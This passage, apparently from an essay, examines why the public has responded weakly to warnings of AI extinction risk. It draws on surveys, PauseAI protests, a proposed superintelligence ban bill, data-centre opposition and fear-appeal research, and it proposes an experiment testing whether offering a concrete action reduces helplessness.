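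Trippenbach and colleagues sorted their respondents into 20 groups by attitude. Members of one group, which they named "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI heavily, worry acutely about its risks, and take part in protests and other civic action much more than the average citizen of their country.

### Evidence that people do push back

In Britain, 42% of adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The most common reasons were concern about privacy and data security (29%) and a preference for working as they already do (22%). Generation Z, the youngest adults, used AI more regularly than older generations but were also more likely to limit it. Devlin and colleagues found this group overwhelmingly confident in its ability to use AI. Many people therefore cut back by choice rather than because they can't cope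 with the technology.

These figures suggest that people don't feel helpless about AI in general, but they are weak evidence of how people feel about the risk of extinction. Someone who keeps medical records out of a chatbot is managing a personal risk and can see the result at once. That person may feel unable to influence what OpenAI builds next, even if they feel able to protect their own data.

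Protests about catastrophic AI risk have been small. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said each of its protests had been bigger than the last.

SmarterArticles uses that number to support its verdict on the public's reaction to the September warnings: "Nothing happened." But the march took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, so its size can't measure that reaction. The blog also notes that AI wasn't among 16 domestic worries in a March Gallup survey. Gallup chose those categories, so AI's absence depends on the survey's design as much as on public concern. The blog also published its verdict only five weeks after the resignation, which left little time for a new movement to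 form.

Voters who felt there was nothing they could do about AI risk can now ask their representatives to support or oppose a specific bill. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI. They formally unveiled it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. The bill may not work, and it may not pass under a president who calls the danger a hoax.

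Local opponents of data centres have had the clearest success, blocking or delaying dozens of projects. Witte's model plausibly explains why. Each data centre is proposed for a specific place, and there is often a public meeting and local officials who can refuse permission. Residents know what to ask for and can see whether they got it, and a victory in one town shows people in other towns that opposition can work.

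The comparison with extinction has limits, because these residents mostly have other worries, and blocking one site may only move it elsewhere. But the campaigns show that people who dislike AI aren't always passive, at least when someone nearby can say no.

### The case against feeling powerless

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London who co-wrote the British report, argues that people have more power than they think. She accepts that technology companies have vast wealth and influence, and that personal choices have limited effect, since someone can ignore AI summaries and still encounter AI at work or in a phone's software. But she says the public has numbers and buying power, and can use them together.

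Devlin cites class-action lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of people who have written to British members of parliament about access to private data. These are good examples of people acting together. The lawsuits also show that her claim of "no regulation to stop" the companies goes too far, because a copyright lawsuit depends on a law that already exists.

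Her examples are less reassuring to someone who fears loss of control. Customers can punish a company for misusing data because the harm becomes known and the company wants to keep them. With superintelligence, the public might learn of the danger too late, and investors could keep funding its development after customers had left. AI development is a choice, but most of the people it affects don't get to make it. A British citizen, for example, has no vote on what companies in California or China may build.

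Inaction may also be reasonable rather than a symptom of fatigue or powerlessness, since most people have more pressing problems. They may understand the warnings about AI perfectly well and still spend their free time on something else, such as a child's medical appointments. In Gallup's March survey, 61% of Americans worried a great deal about health care. In the five countries Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives that much.

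This argument explains a lot of the silence, but it doesn't show that the danger is small or that people are content. It also doesn't explain why so many Americans want more control over AI and feel they have little. Feeling powerless may also affect people's priorities, since it makes sense to spend time on problems they can do something about. If so, some people who rank AI low might rank it higher if they saw a response that could work.

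### Does offering an action help?

A 1965 experiment suggests that practical instructions can greatly affect whether people act on a health warning. The psychologists Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students at Yale booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map showing where to get vaccinated and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who didn't get the instructions. The more frightening booklet made little difference to how many students went.

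Research on climate change has looked more directly at feelings of helplessness. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009) found that dramatic pictures of disaster made climate change seem important but left people feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures of practical measures, such as saving energy at home, made them feel more able to act. Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart (2016) found that messages about the effectiveness of political action increased people's hope, and that more hopeful people were more willing to take part.

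These results come from research on health and climate change, so they only suggest what might happen with AI. People in the tetanus experiment could get an effective vaccine in a few minutes. Emailing a member of Congress is just as easy, but nobody can promise that it will reduce the risk of extinction. In Witte's terms, instructions for sending the email would make people more confident that they can do it, but would not necessarily persuade them that it would work.

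Existing AI research is relevant but doesn't settle whether people feel less helpless when a warning includes something they can do. Trippenbach and colleagues compared different themes, but didn't test the same warning with and without an action to take. Engagious recommends ending a script by discussing regulation, but reports no measure of how helpless its listeners felt.

In a useful test, researchers would give two groups the same warning and ask one group to do something specific, such as sign a petition for independent safety tests. They would ask both groups how helpless they felt and whether they wanted to read more about AI, then ask again some weeks later. The delay matters because signing a petition may bring immediate relief but leave people feeling more helpless than before if it has no effect.
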